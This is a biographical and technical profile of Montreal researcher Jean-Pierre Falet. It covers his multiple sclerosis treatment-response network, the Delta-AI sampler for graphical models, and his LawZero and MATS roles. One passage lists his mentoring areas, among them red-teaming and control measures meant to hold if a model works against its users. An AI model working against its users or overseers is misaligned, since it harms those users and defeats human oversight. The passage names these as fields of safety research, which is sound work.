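# Jean-Pierre Falet: from clinical neurology to machine learning at Mila and LawZero

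## Medical training and the move into machine learning

Jean-Pierre Falet is a machine learning researcher in Montreal who trained first as a physician and neurologist. He is a research scientist at LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He is also completing a PhD in computer science under Bengio at Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. He first published research on multiple sclerosis, building a model to predict which patients a drug would help. He has since published on methods for sampling from large probability models and for finding the wrong steps in a language model's reasoning.

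### Neurology and research at McGill

Most of the dates in his career come from *Jean-Pierre Falet*, his mentor profile at MATS, a programme that pairs junior AI safety researchers with experienced ones. He received his medical degree from McGill University in 2017, completed a neurology residency there in 2022 and earned a McGill master's degree in neuroscience in 2023. The profile gives no starting date for his PhD or his LawZero job and mentions no current clinical post.

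Falet did research during his neurology residency, at least towards the end of it. In his master's thesis, *Using deep learning for predictive enrichment of clinical trials*, submitted in February 2023, Falet (2023) thanked a Quebec training programme for specialty residents who want a research career, run jointly by the province's health research fund (FRQS) and health ministry (MSSS). He was in Phase 1, which adds research training to a residency. On the application form, FRQS (2020) asked candidates for their current year of residency and the share of their time they spent on research. Falet also had a master's scholarship from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research and an award from the Multiple Sclerosis Society of Canada. At the American Academy of Neurology's 2022 meeting, he explained his multiple sclerosis work to other neurologists in an interview, which VJNeurology published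 as *Deep learning can predict treatment response in patients with progressive MS*.

McGill University's *Clinician Investigator Program* lets residents take a master's or a doctorate alongside their clinical work. Falet's path resembles this, but neither MATS nor his thesis acknowledgements place him in the programme. Mila lists among his publications a study of how McGill's physician-scientists fare. It followed 549 graduates: 31 from the joint MD-PhD, 97 from the Clinician Investigator Program and 421 with a medical degree only. The two research groups had similar publication records, and both did better than the medical-degree-only group on every measure. Clinician Investigator graduates were comparatively more productive during residency. People who sign up for research training probably differ from those who don't, so the gap is weak evidence of what the training itself does. Mila's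 entry has the abstract but no author list, so Falet's part in the study is unclear. He was not one of the physician-scientists it counted, because they had all finished their programmes by 2017 and his master's came six years later.

Tal Arbel and Douglas Arnold supervised that master's. Arbel is an engineering professor at McGill who applies machine learning to medical images. Arnold, at the Montreal Neurological Institute, studies multiple sclerosis with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and he oversaw the collection of the clinical trial data that Falet used. They are still working on the same problem. In April 2025 the International Progressive MS Alliance (2025) announced €675,000 over two years for their project to predict, from MRI, how a patient's disability will progress and how the patient will respond to different treatments. Doina Precup, a McGill computer scientist whose field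 is reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards), sat on Falet's advisory committee with Yasser Iturria-Medina. She also suggested some of the simpler models that he tested his own against.

His closest student collaborator was Joshua Durso-Finley, who worked under Arbel on estimating treatment response from brain scans. According to RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily*, Durso-Finley has since defended a PhD thesis on finding subgroups of patients who respond to a treatment, and now works as a machine learning engineer at Google.

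The one research chapter of Falet's thesis had already appeared in *Nature Communications* as *Estimating individual treatment effect on disability progression in multiple sclerosis* (Falet, Durso-Finley and colleagues, 2022). In the thesis's statement of contributions, Falet wrote that he conceived the hypothesis, implemented all the methods, ran all the experiments and wrote the entire manuscript. Arnold helped him frame the problem. Durso-Finley, Brennan Nichyporuk and Julien Schroeter advised on the design and tuning of the network, and Nichyporuk reviewed the code.

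Falet was equally frank about his part in four other papers he co-authored as a master's student. He described his scientific contribution to three of them as minor, though he did much of the writing on two. Those three dealt with synthetic brain images, separating signs of disease from ordinary anatomy in a scan, and how different annotators' habits affect software that outlines lesions. The exception is *Personalized Prediction of Future Lesion Activity and Treatment Effect in Multiple Sclerosis*, by Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues (2022), whose methods came partly from Falet's own chapter. Durso-Finley is the first author of that paper, but Falet is the first author of an abstract with the same title that appeared in a neurology journal that June (Falet, Durso-Finley and colleagues, 2022). Author order in this group is therefore a poor guide to who did what, and even less reliable as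 a guide to who supervised whom.

Falet's affiliations on these papers fit the MATS dates. The May 2022 preprint version of the main article, *Estimating treatment effect for individuals with progressive multiple sclerosis using deep learning* (Falet, Durso-Finley and colleagues, 2022), lists him at McGill's neurology department and its Centre for Intelligent Machines, which belongs to electrical and computer engineering. The September journal version adds Mila. The conference paper with Durso-Finley had already listed the engineering address together with Mila's. His first tie to Mila therefore seems to have come through Arbel's group at McGill, before he worked with Bengio. Falet picked up some of the technical side as a neurology resident through courses in mathematics and computer science, which he thanked his neuroscience programme for letting him take. He also thanked Nichyporuk and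 another colleague, Justin Szeto, for helping him set up his computing pipeline.

### Université de Montréal and LawZero

Falet's change of subject is clear in *Delta-AI* (Falet, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which presents a faster way to sample from graphical models, a type of probability model. The paper involves no patients, and it lists only Mila and Université de Montréal as his affiliations. He shares first authorship with Hae Beom Lee and Esmeralda Whitammer. The other authors include Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie, who holds a Canada Research Chair in neural computation and interfacing. The method grew out of GFlowNets, samplers that build an object step by step, which Precup and Bengio had helped introduce in a 2021 paper. There was therefore at least one research link between Falet's committee at McGill and the group he joined, though he has not said in these papers how the move came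 about.

Falet acknowledged support from FRQS and the health ministry in *Delta-AI* too, so a program for physicians who want research careers was now supporting work with no medical content. He later won a Vanier scholarship, a Canadian award for doctoral students. It pays $50,000 a year for three years, according to Polytechnique Montréal's *Awards and Honors*, and selectors weigh academic excellence, research potential and leadership equally.

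Falet continued to work on neurology after moving into machine learning. In April 2025 he was joint first author and corresponding author of *The role of AI for MRI-analysis in multiple sclerosis* (Falet, Nobile and colleagues, 2025), a review for clinicians and researchers whose co-authors included Arbel, Arnold and Durso-Finley. The paper lists his affiliations as McGill's neurology department, McGill's Centre for Intelligent Machines and Mila, although he was well into his time at Université de Montréal. Affiliations on papers tend to reflect the project, so they can't date a change of job very precisely.

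Falet's affiliation with LawZero first appears on the current version of *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding errors in language models' reasoning. Of its eight authors, only Falet and Bengio list LawZero. Minsu Kim, who shares first authorship with Falet, is affiliated with Mila and the Korean university KAIST, and co-author Oliver Richardson is at Mila and Université de Montréal. No source says when Falet joined LawZero. He most likely joined in the second half of 2025 or later, since the nonprofit launched in June 2025, but he could have been involved before the launch. The paper's acknowledgements mention the Vanier scholarship.

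According to his MATS profile, Falet aims to design "model-based AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees". A model-based system works from an explicit model of how its surroundings behave, and a quantitative guarantee would be something like a calculated upper limit on the chance of harm. His main technical interest is probabilistic inference in graphical models, and he draws on neurology and neuroscience to understand how people think. He also wants to apply advances in AI to clinical uses where safety is critical.

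He mentors in the LawZero stream at MATS. The focus areas on his profile are much broader than his papers and include agent foundations (the theory of what an agent is), dangerous capability tests, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and control (safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its users). The areas closest to his published work are monitoring and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check). Kim and colleagues propose their error-finding method for monitoring, among other things.

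### Training, latent variables and posteriors

Three ideas come up repeatedly in this work. The first is how a neural network learns. A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. It passes its input through layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing any negative result with zero. Deep learning means using networks with many such layers. Training means choosing the weights so that the outputs come close to known answers, and for a network that predicts a number the usual measure of failure is the mean squared error:

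$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_w(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the input for example $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's output with weights $w$, and $n$ is the number of examples. In Falet's multiple sclerosis study, $x_i$ was a set of 19 measurements of a patient at the start of a trial and $y_i$ was the rate at which that patient's disability score then changed. The computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect $L$, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers $L$. It repeats this many times, usually on small batches of examples. Language models learn in much the same way, except that the right answer is the next piece of text, and the error is larger when the network gave that text less probability.

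A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, including their noise, and then predict poorly on new data, a problem called overfitting. This is a serious concern in medicine, where data may be available for only a few hundred patients. The standard defence is to keep some data out of training and monitor the error on it. Falet and colleagues stopped each training run when the error on held-out patients was lowest, and kept another group of patients aside for the final test. In the 2025 review, Falet and colleagues describe this concern with new cases as what distinguishes machine learning, which looks for patterns that will predict well on new data, from classical statistics, which uses a sample to learn about a population.

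The second idea is the latent variable, an unobserved quantity in a model that has to be inferred from the data. In a diagnosis, for example, the neurologist sees symptoms and scans, and the disease that produces them is latent. In one experiment in *Delta-AI*, the data are the pixels of handwritten digits, and 164 yes-or-no latent variables are meant to account for them. In the reasoning paper, each step of a language model's reasoning has one latent variable, which represents whether that step is correct.

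The third is the posterior, which is the set of probabilities one should give to the possible values of an unknown after taking the evidence into account. Bayes' rule supplies it. For an unknown $z$ and evidence $x$,

$$P(z \mid x) = \frac{P(z)\,P(x \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} P(z')\,P(x \mid z')}$$

where $P(z)$ is the probability of $z$ before the evidence, $P(x \mid z)$ is the probability of seeing that evidence if $z$ is true, and the sum runs over every value $z'$ that the unknown could take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the patients sent to a clinic have a certain disease, and that a sign on the scan turns up in 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. For a patient with the sign, the top of the fraction is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the bottom is 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The posterior probability of disease is about 31%, three times what it was before the scan and still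 well short of even odds.

The bottom of the fraction has two terms for one yes-or-no unknown and $2^N$ for $N$ of them, one for each combination of answers. A chain of 13 reasoning steps, about the longest in the reasoning paper's logic puzzles, has 8,192 combinations of right and wrong steps, and a language model would have to score each one. The 164 switches in *Delta-AI* have about 2 × 10⁴⁹ combinations, more than any computer could ever add up. The multiple sclerosis network avoids this difficulty because it returns a single estimate for each patient and never computes a posterior. Falet's two later papers are about computing or approximating the posterior without doing the whole sum.

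## Predicting which patients benefit from multiple sclerosis drugs

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. Most patients have the relapsing-remitting form, in which attacks come and go. In the primary progressive form, disability builds up steadily from the beginning. Many drugs prevent attacks, but few slow the build-up of disability. In a 2022 paper, Falet and colleagues attributed this partly to how companies have to test such drugs, and proposed a way to make the first tests much smaller.

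Companies can first test a drug against attacks in a short, fairly small trial, because inflammation leaves new lesions that show up on MRI. Progression has no equally good early marker. Researchers have tried brain shrinkage, but it isn't clear that a drug's effect on shrinkage predicts its effect on disability. In 297 patients from two trials, Falet and colleagues detected no difference in shrinkage between drug and placebo after 48 weeks, even though one of the two drugs had slowed disability in its full trial. Without a reliable early marker, companies have often taken drugs against progression straight to large, expensive trials, and most of these programmes failed to show that the drug worked.

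If a drug helps only some patients, the others dilute its average effect, so a trial must be very large to detect it. The proposed remedy is predictive enrichment, which means selecting the patients predicted to respond most so that the trial needs fewer participants.

### Estimating an effect that nobody observes

To pick those patients, one would like to know each person's individual treatment effect, the difference between the outcome on the drug and the same person's outcome without it:

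$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

Here $Y_i(1)$ is patient $i$'s outcome on the drug and $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome on placebo. Each patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so one of the two terms is always missing. This is a particular problem for machine learning, because there is no right answer to train the network on.

The usual way round it is to estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect among patients who share a set of characteristics $x$:

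$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) \mid x] - E[Y(0) \mid x]$$

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to the drug or placebo at random. The outcomes of placebo patients with characteristics $x$ therefore show how similar patients on the drug would have done, on average, without it. Each half of the formula becomes an ordinary prediction problem with known outcomes, and the estimated effect is the predicted outcome on the drug minus the predicted outcome on placebo. This effect is an average, so two patients with identical measurements get the same estimate even if only one would respond to the drug.

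### How the model works

Falet and colleagues pooled six randomised trials with 3,830 patients. Three enrolled people with relapsing-remitting disease. OPERA I and II compared ocrelizumab with interferon, and BRAVO compared laquinimod with interferon and placebo. The other three enrolled people with primary progressive disease and compared one drug with placebo: ocrelizumab in ORATORIO, rituximab in OLYMPUS and laquinimod in ARPEGGIO. Ocrelizumab and rituximab are anti-CD20 antibodies, which deplete immune cells called B cells, while laquinimod works very differently.

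The network's 19 inputs include age, sex, years since the first symptoms, disability scores, timed walking and hand tests, and three MRI measures (total lesion volume, brain volume and the number of actively inflamed lesions). It predicts change in the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS), which runs from 0 (no disability) to 10 (death), mostly in half-point steps. Trials normally measure the time until a patient's score has risen by a set amount. Falet and colleagues trained on the yearly rate of change instead, because the set amount depends on a single, coarse score at the first visit, which makes that time a noisy training label.

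The measurements first pass through a layer that all treatments share, called the trunk. The network then splits into branches, one for each treatment. Training on a patient's record updates the trunk and only the branch for the treatment that patient received. The trunk can therefore learn from all patients what drives the disease, while each branch learns how the disease progresses under one treatment.

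Falet and colleagues trained the network in two stages because there were far fewer primary progressive patients. They first trained it on 2,520 relapsing-remitting patients, with one branch for each of the five treatments in those trials. They then removed these branches, fixed the trunk's weights, and added two new branches, one for anti-CD20 antibodies and one for placebo. They trained the new branches on 695 patients from ORATORIO and OLYMPUS. They did this on four different splits of the training data and averaged the four resulting models.

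### Results on held-out patients

The main test used the remaining 297 patients from ORATORIO and OLYMPUS. A second used 318 patients from ARPEGGIO to see whether a model trained on anti-CD20 drugs could also identify patients who respond to laquinimod. Both tests used the standard outcome, a one-point rise in EDSS (half a point for patients who start above 5.5) that lasts at least 24 weeks.

The results are hazard ratios, meaning the rate of progression in the drug group divided by the rate in the placebo group, so a ratio below 1 favours the drug. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

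| Patients, by predicted response | Anti-CD20 antibodies | Laquinimod |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.743 (0.482–1.15) | 0.667 (0.369–1.2) |
| Top half | 0.492 (0.266–0.912) | 0.492 (0.219–1.11) |
| Bottom half | 1.11 (0.599–2.05) | 0.945 (0.392–2.28) |
| Top 30% | 0.361 (0.165–0.79) | 0.338 (0.131–0.872) |
| Bottom 70% | 0.976 (0.578–1.65) | 0.967 (0.447–2.09) |

Taken at face value, these results mean that the anti-CD20 drugs halved the rate of progression in the top half of patients and had no effect on the rest. The pattern also appears when ORATORIO is considered by itself, where the ratio fell from 0.661 for all 188 test patients to 0.282 for the top 30%.

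But the groups are small. The top 30% in the anti-CD20 test is 92 people, and the interval around 0.361 runs from a very large benefit to a modest one. The paper's p values also compare drug with placebo inside each group, whereas the claim that the model can rank patients depends on the top group benefiting more than the bottom one. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives p values for that difference of about 0.07 for the two halves and 0.04 for the top 30% against the rest. For laquinimod, they are about 0.3 and 0.09. This is decent evidence that the ranking works, but considerably weaker than the headline ratios suggest.

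Laquinimod is the harder test in one respect, because all of its patients came from a trial that wasn't used in the final stage of training. But the first stage included BRAVO, so the frozen trunk had already learned from relapsing-remitting patients on laquinimod. Falet and colleagues took the result as a sign that some predictors of response are shared between drugs. They said that testing this properly needs data from drugs with more varied mechanisms, including ones that protect nerve cells directly.

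### Simpler models and the role of prognosis

To compare models, the paper uses a score based on the extra time without confirmed progression that patients on the drug gained over two years. A model does well if this gain keeps growing as one narrows the selection to the patients it ranks highest. These are some of the scores, with higher being better:

| Model | Anti-CD20 antibodies | Laquinimod |
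|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0565 | 0.0211 |
| Network without the first training stage | 0.0486 | 0.0190 |
| Lesion volume divided by disease duration | 0.0432 | 0.0164 |
| Network that predicts progression on placebo only | 0.0408 | 0.0170 |
| Cox model (standard survival statistics) | 0.0305 | 0.0031 |
| Ridge regression (a linear model) | 0.0227 | 0.0194 |

The full network scores highest on both drugs, but dividing one number by another, which needs no training, gets about three quarters of its score. The table gives no margins of error, and with test sets this small, some of the gaps could easily be noise.

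The placebo-only network is the more troubling comparison because it has no information about any drug. It ranks patients on the assumption that those getting worse fastest have the most to gain. If a drug slowed everyone's progression by the same proportion, fast progressors would gain the most time, and a model of prognosis would score well without identifying who responds. But the hazard ratio would then be the same across groups, because it is a proportion. The fall from 0.743 to 0.361 therefore suggests that the full network detects something beyond prognosis, though the wide intervals leave this uncertain. Some of what it detects is certainly prognosis, since 30% of all placebo patients in the test progressed over two years, compared with 39% of those in the top 30%.

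Falet and colleagues accepted that poor prognosis predicts benefit, and suggested that a prognostic model might be the better choice for a drug unlike those in the training data. But prognosis is hard to predict. *Machine-learning-based prediction of disability progression in multiple sclerosis* (De Brouwer, Becker and colleagues, 2024) used records from 146 clinics to predict progression over two years. Given one patient who progressed and one who didn't, its models assigned the higher risk to the patient who progressed about 71% of the time, and about 65% in primary progressive disease.

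The predicted responders were slightly younger than the others, had been ill for less time (6.1 years against 8.7, comparing the two halves) and had more disability. They also had ten times as many actively inflamed lesions, 1.62 on average against 0.16. The model is probably not just finding people with a lot of inflammation, which is what these drugs treat, because the number of inflamed lesions was a poor predictor by itself. Total lesion volume also predicted poorly, and only the speed at which lesions had built up did well.

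### What selection would save in a trial

Falet and colleagues then worked out how large a two-year trial of a similar drug would have to be, with two patients on the drug for each one on placebo and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The standard formula starts from the number of patients who must progress during the trial:

$$D = \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{k h + 1}{h - 1}\right)^2 (1.96 + 0.84)^2$$

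where $h$ is the hazard ratio and $k = 2$ is the ratio of drug to placebo patients. With $h = 0.743$ this comes to about 367 progressions. Roughly a quarter of patients progress within two years, so the trial needs some 1,400 people. The paper's figure, from unrounded rates, is 1,374. With $h = 0.492$, the ratio for the top half, about 60 progressions are enough. That means randomising 245 patients, whom the trial would find by screening 490 and keeping the half with the best predictions. The trial randomises less than a fifth as many people and screens about a third as many. A one-year trial would go from 2,435 patients to 371.

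These calculations assume that the true ratio is 0.492. If it were 0.266, the favourable end of the interval, the same formula would give a sample size of only about 100 patients. At the other end, 0.912, it would give more than 10,000. A company that randomised 245 people based on the central estimate could easily run a trial with little chance of success.

The proposed trial design deals with part of this risk. The main group would consist of predicted responders and be large enough to detect an effect. A smaller group of predicted non-responders would be randomised in parallel to give a rough idea of whether the model was wrong about them, and a pre-planned analysis could combine the two groups. If the drug worked in the main group, a larger trial with looser entry criteria would follow. This design protects against ruling out patients who would have benefited, but it does less to prevent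 the main group from being too small because the model was too optimistic.

The test was also retrospective, and Falet and colleagues excluded patients who had spent less than 24 weeks in a trial, had fewer than two visits or lacked one of the 19 measurements. That left 1,310 primary progressive patients, while *A data-driven model of disability progression in progressive multiple sclerosis* (Garbarino, Tur and colleagues, 2024) kept 1,521 from the same three trials. Randomisation makes two groups comparable at the start, but removing people who left early can make them less comparable, for example if more patients left the drug group because of side effects. Falet and colleagues warned that their data don't exactly reproduce the original trials. The trial data are not public, so researchers who want to check the results have to ask whoever controls each dataset for access.

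The paper lists two further limitations. Neural networks are hard to interpret and overfit more easily than linear models. The trials also lasted only a few years, so some patients predicted not to respond might benefit from taking the drug for longer.

### Predicting lesions from MRI

The 2022 companion paper with Durso-Finley applied the same trunk-and-branches design to whole brain scans, whereas the main paper used only three numbers from each scan. Durso-Finley and colleagues used data from 1,817 relapsing-remitting patients in BRAVO, OPERA I and II and a fourth trial, DEFINE, to predict how many new or enlarging lesions each patient would have between the first and second year of treatment. For patients on placebo, their model scored 0.80 at identifying those with fewer than three such lesions, compared with 0.72 for a model without the images and 0.46 for guessing. On ocrelizumab,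 99.6% of patients had fewer than three, which left almost nothing to predict.

They also sorted patients into thirds by predicted benefit and compared actual lesion counts on each drug and on placebo. For all four drugs, the top third had a significantly larger reduction in lesions than the bottom third. For laquinimod, the middle and bottom thirds were indistinguishable. The model could also recommend a treatment after applying a penalty to stronger drugs. Doctor and patient set the penalty according to how much they worry about side effects. The weak point is the choice of outcome, because preventing new lesions may, as the paper acknowledges, do only a little for long-term disability, which the main paper tried to predict.

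Falet was second author of a follow-up that added uncertainty. Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Image-Based Precision Medicine with Uncertainty-Aware Causal Models*, had each branch give a spread of likely lesion counts as well as a best guess, using 2,389 patients from the same four trials. This offers a second way to enrich a trial. They measured a trial's power as

$$z = \frac{\text{average effect}}{\sqrt{\text{variance on drug} + \text{variance on placebo}}}$$

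Falet's original method increases the fraction's numerator by selecting patients with large predicted effects, while the 2023 method reduces the denominator by selecting patients whose predictions are more certain. Among patients with similar predicted effects, keeping those with more certain predictions made the difference between drug and placebo clearer.

The group returned to predicting disability with Falet as third author. In *Probabilistic Temporal Prediction of Continuous Disease Trajectories and Treatment Effects*, Durso-Finley, Barile and colleagues (2024) used a scan and clinical data to predict each patient's disability score (EDSS) over 96 weeks, in more than 3,600 patients from six trials. They ran the model 30 times per patient with different random noise and used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. The model's mean squared error was 0.575, compared with 0.662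 for the better of two simpler networks. The evidence on treatment effects is weaker. The 2022 papers compared real outcomes, but this one measures benefit as a difference in predicted scores, so groups sorted by predicted benefit will differ on that measure even if the predictions are wrong.

### Later work and use in trials

Two of Falet's co-authors, Francesca Bovis and Maria Pia Sormani, have since applied a simpler method to another drug. Bovis, Kappos and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Treatment Response in Progressive MS*, used a trial of siponimod in 1,645 people with secondary progressive disease, the steady worsening that can follow years of relapses. For EDSS, their whole model is one line:

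$$\ln(\text{hazard ratio}) = -1.23 + 0.01 \times \text{age} + 0.08 \times \text{EDSS} - 0.05 \times \text{relapses in the past two years}$$

A 45-year-old with a score of 5 on the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS) and one recent relapse has a predicted log hazard ratio of −0.43, which is a hazard ratio of 0.65. In 493 held-out patients, the hazard ratio was 0.58 (0.35–0.94) for predicted responders and 1.26 (0.73–2.18) for the others.

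This supports the general idea that patients with progressive disease can be ranked by likely benefit, but it doesn't validate Falet's network and in some ways counts against it. When Bovis and colleagues added more variables to the EDSS score, their result held up in 57% of repeated data splits, down from 71%. They warned of overfitting even in their own short formula, and Falet's model has 19 inputs. The two studies also found opposite patterns in disability, which was lower among responders to siponimod but higher among Falet's predicted responders. That could reflect the different drug and form of the disease, or noise in one of the studies.

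Other groups have used different methods. *A hierarchical modelling approach for Bayesian Causal Forests on longitudinal data* (2025) uses decision trees to look for differences in response. In *Extrapolating from trials to clinic*, Bielekova, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 61 published trials to work out which patients are unlikely to benefit. *Spatio-Temporal Conditional Diffusion Models for Forecasting Future Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Masks* (2025) forecasts where lesions will appear on each treatment, and *FORESEE-MS* (2026) forecasts where they will appear from a single scan, without treatment information. None of these papers tests the 2022 model on new patients.

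No prospective trial appears to have used the model to choose its patients, either. In their 2025 review, Falet and colleagues wrote that effect estimation "could" help trials in this way, but named no trial that had tried it. A conventional phase 3 trial has since succeeded in a form of the disease where earlier ones had failed. Cleveland Clinic's *Disability Progression Slowed for First Time in Nonrelapsing Secondary Progressive Multiple Sclerosis* reports that tolebrutinib, a pill, delayed disability progression by 31%. The trial's data would be a good test of Falet's method, since tolebrutinib belongs to a different class from any drug the network was trained on.

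## Delta-AI, a faster way to sample from graphical models

Falet's 2023 paper is about how to draw samples from a probability distribution over many linked variables, a problem common to statistics, physics and machine learning. He wrote it with Lee, Whitammer, Lajoie, Bengio, Chen Sun, Dragos Secrieru, Thomas Jiralerspong and Dinghuai Zhang. They presented it as a poster at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences.

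### Why sampling is hard

A probabilistic graphical model is a joint probability distribution drawn as a graph, whose edges show which variables depend directly on one another. It is often written as a product of factors, each of which is a positive function of a few variables:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_k \phi_k(x_{S_k})$$

Here $x$ gives a value to every variable, $S_k$ is the set of variables in factor $k$, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

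In a chain of three binary variables, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each neighbouring pair might have a factor of 2 if the two values are equal and 1 if they differ. The assignment 000 then scores 2 × 2 = 4, and 010 scores 1 × 1 = 1. The scores of all eight assignments add up to 18, so 000 has probability 4/18.

Scoring one assignment is easy even with many variables, but $Z$ is a sum over all assignments, which soon has too many terms to compute, like the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule. Sampling has the same problem, because the right probability for the first variable depends on all the possible values of the others. According to *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026), exact methods need computation that grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, while the methods that scale can give badly wrong probabilities.

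The traditional answer is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from some assignment and keeps making small random changes. In Gibbs sampling, the simplest version for this kind of model, each step redraws one variable from its probabilities given its neighbours. This gives correct samples if it runs for long enough, but that can take extremely long when the likely assignments form separate clusters. If the factor for equal neighbours in the chain were 1,000 instead of 2, 000 and 111 would have nearly all the probability. Starting from 000, redrawing $a$ would change it about once in a thousand tries, and redrawing $b$ about once in a million.

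Amortized inference does the work in advance. One trains a neural network to produce samples, after which each new sample is cheap. Falet later used the same idea to judge the steps in a language model's reasoning. GFlowNets (generative flow networks) are amortized samplers, and here they work by choosing one variable's value at a time. Training aims to make the probability of each finished object proportional to a reward, which in a graphical model is the product of the factors, $R(x)$. One standard loss, trajectory balance, is

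$$L_{TB}(x) = \left(\log Z_\theta + \log q_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\right)^2$$

where $q_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the sampler produces $x$ and $Z_\theta$ is a learned estimate of $Z$. In the example, a perfect sampler produces 000 with probability 2/9, and 18 × 2/9 = 4, so the loss is zero.

The sampler can compute $R(x)$ only after every variable has a value. With 1,000 variables, it makes 1,000 choices to get one number, which doesn't show which choices were bad. Detailed balance, another GFlowNet loss, compares consecutive steps, but it uses learned scores for the half-finished objects. Only the last of these scores is tied to the real reward, so training has to pass information about the reward back from the last step to the earlier ones. GFlowNets also share a weakness with other samplers that learn from their own output. Raykov and Veiga (2026) point out in *Information-Geometric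 Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* that a sampler rarely visits regions to which it gives almost no probability, so it learns little about them even if their reward is high.

### Flipping one variable

Delta-AI gets its training signal by comparing two assignments, $x$ and $x'$, that differ in only one variable, $u$. In the ratio $p(x)/p(x')$, $Z$ and every factor that doesn't contain $u$ cancel.

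The sampler's probabilities simplify in the same way. It draws the variables in a fixed order, each depending on a few earlier ones, its parents:

$$q(x) = \prod_v q(x_v \mid x_{Pa(v)})$$

Changing $u$ affects only the probability of $u$ itself and those of its children, the variables that have $u$ as a parent. Let $F_u(x)$ be the product of all the factors that contain $u$, and let $Q_u(x)$ be the sampler's probability for $u$ multiplied by those for its children:

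$$Q_u(x) = q(x_u \mid x_{Pa(u)}) \prod_{c \in Ch(u)} q(x_c \mid x_{Pa(c)})$$

where $Ch(u)$ is the set of $u$'s children. If the sampler matches the model, the flip must change both products by the same ratio:

$$\frac{F_u(x)}{F_u(x')} = \frac{Q_u(x)}{Q_u(x')}$$

For the chain, suppose the sampler draws $a$ as 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, then makes $b$ a copy of $a$ with probability 2/3, and $c$ a copy of $b$ with probability 2/3. If all three start equal, flipping $c$ breaks one match, so the factor ratio is 2/1 = 2, and the sampler's ratio is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. Flipping $b$ instead breaks two matches, so the factor ratio is 2 × 2 = 4. The sampler's ratio is also 4, the product of 2 for $b$ given $a$ and 2 for $c$ given $b$.

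The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

$$L_\Delta = \left(\log\frac{F_u(x)}{F_u(x')} - \log\frac{Q_u(x)}{Q_u(x')}\right)^2$$

If the sampler copied with probability 0.9, flipping $c$ would give a ratio of 9 under the sampler and 2 under the factors, for a loss of about 2.3. Training would then lower the copying probability towards 2/3.

Falet and colleagues proved that the constraint holds for every assignment and every single flip exactly when $p = q$. The cancellation above proves one direction. For the other, the constraint means that $p(x)/q(x)$ doesn't change when one variable flips. Any assignment can be turned into any other by a series of single flips, so $p/q$ is the same everywhere, and since both distributions add up to 1, they are equal. The proof requires every assignment to have a probability above zero, because forbidding some assignments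 could block the path between two others.

The sampler must also be able to represent the model, which can require extra edges. Suppose four variables form a loop, $a$–$b$–$c$–$d$, and the sampler draws $a$ first, then $b$ and $d$, then $c$. In the model, $b$ and $d$ are related through $c$ even when $a$ is known, so the sampler needs a direct link between them. In general, a step called chordalization adds edges until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.

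The training procedure is then:

1. Add the missing edges and choose an order in which to draw the variables.
2. Draw an assignment from the current sampler, or from a flattened version of it that tries unlikely values more often.
3. Pick a variable at random and change its value.
4. Compute the loss from the factors and conditional probabilities that involve this variable, and adjust the network's weights to reduce it.
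5. Repeat from step 2 until training converges.

Two methods avoid most of the computation that step 2 would otherwise spend filling in every variable. The loss for $u$ needs only $u$ and its neighbours in the completed graph, so if the order puts those variables first, training can fill in just those and leave the rest blank. Falet and colleagues therefore trained one network on many different orders, masking out of the input any variable that isn't a parent. This also lets the trained sampler draw some of the variables without the others. When they kept a single order, they drew full samples only occasionally, for example every ten training steps, and reused them in between.

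### Tests on synthetic models

The first tests used artificial models whose factors were known. Some were Ising models, which come from the physics of magnetism. Each variable in an Ising model is +1 or −1 and pulls its neighbours towards the same or the opposite value. Falet and colleagues arranged the variables in a ladder or a square lattice. In a third type of model, each factor was a tiny random neural network with four inputs. The models had 64 or 1,024 variables.

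Falet and colleagues compared Delta-AI with trajectory balance, detailed balance and a version of detailed balance that gives partial rewards before a sample is complete. Each method trained the same kind of network on the same graph, with five random seeds. To score the samplers, they ran 10,000 Gibbs chains for 10,000 steps each and measured how much probability each sampler assigned to the results. Delta-AI converged fastest in actual computing time. It was also faster than GFlowNets in which the sampling order is flexible and not based on the graph.

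The next test compared Delta-AI's training time with the running time of 10,000 independent Gibbs chains, and of a variant that uses gradients to choose which variable to change. These models had 64 or 256 variables and were five to ten times as sharp as the Ising models in the first comparison, which made it harder to move between likely assignments. Delta-AI's samples were poor at first but soon became much closer to the reference samples than the chains' samples were. Training the network took less time than the chains needed to reach all the clusters. Once trained, the network can draw more samples with very little computation, so its advantage grows with the number of samples needed.

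Some of Delta-AI's lead may come from a technique called annealing, in which it trained on a smoothed version of each model that gradually became sharper. The long reference chains also used annealing, because otherwise they tended to get stuck in a few dominant clusters. The paper describes no annealing for the competing chains.

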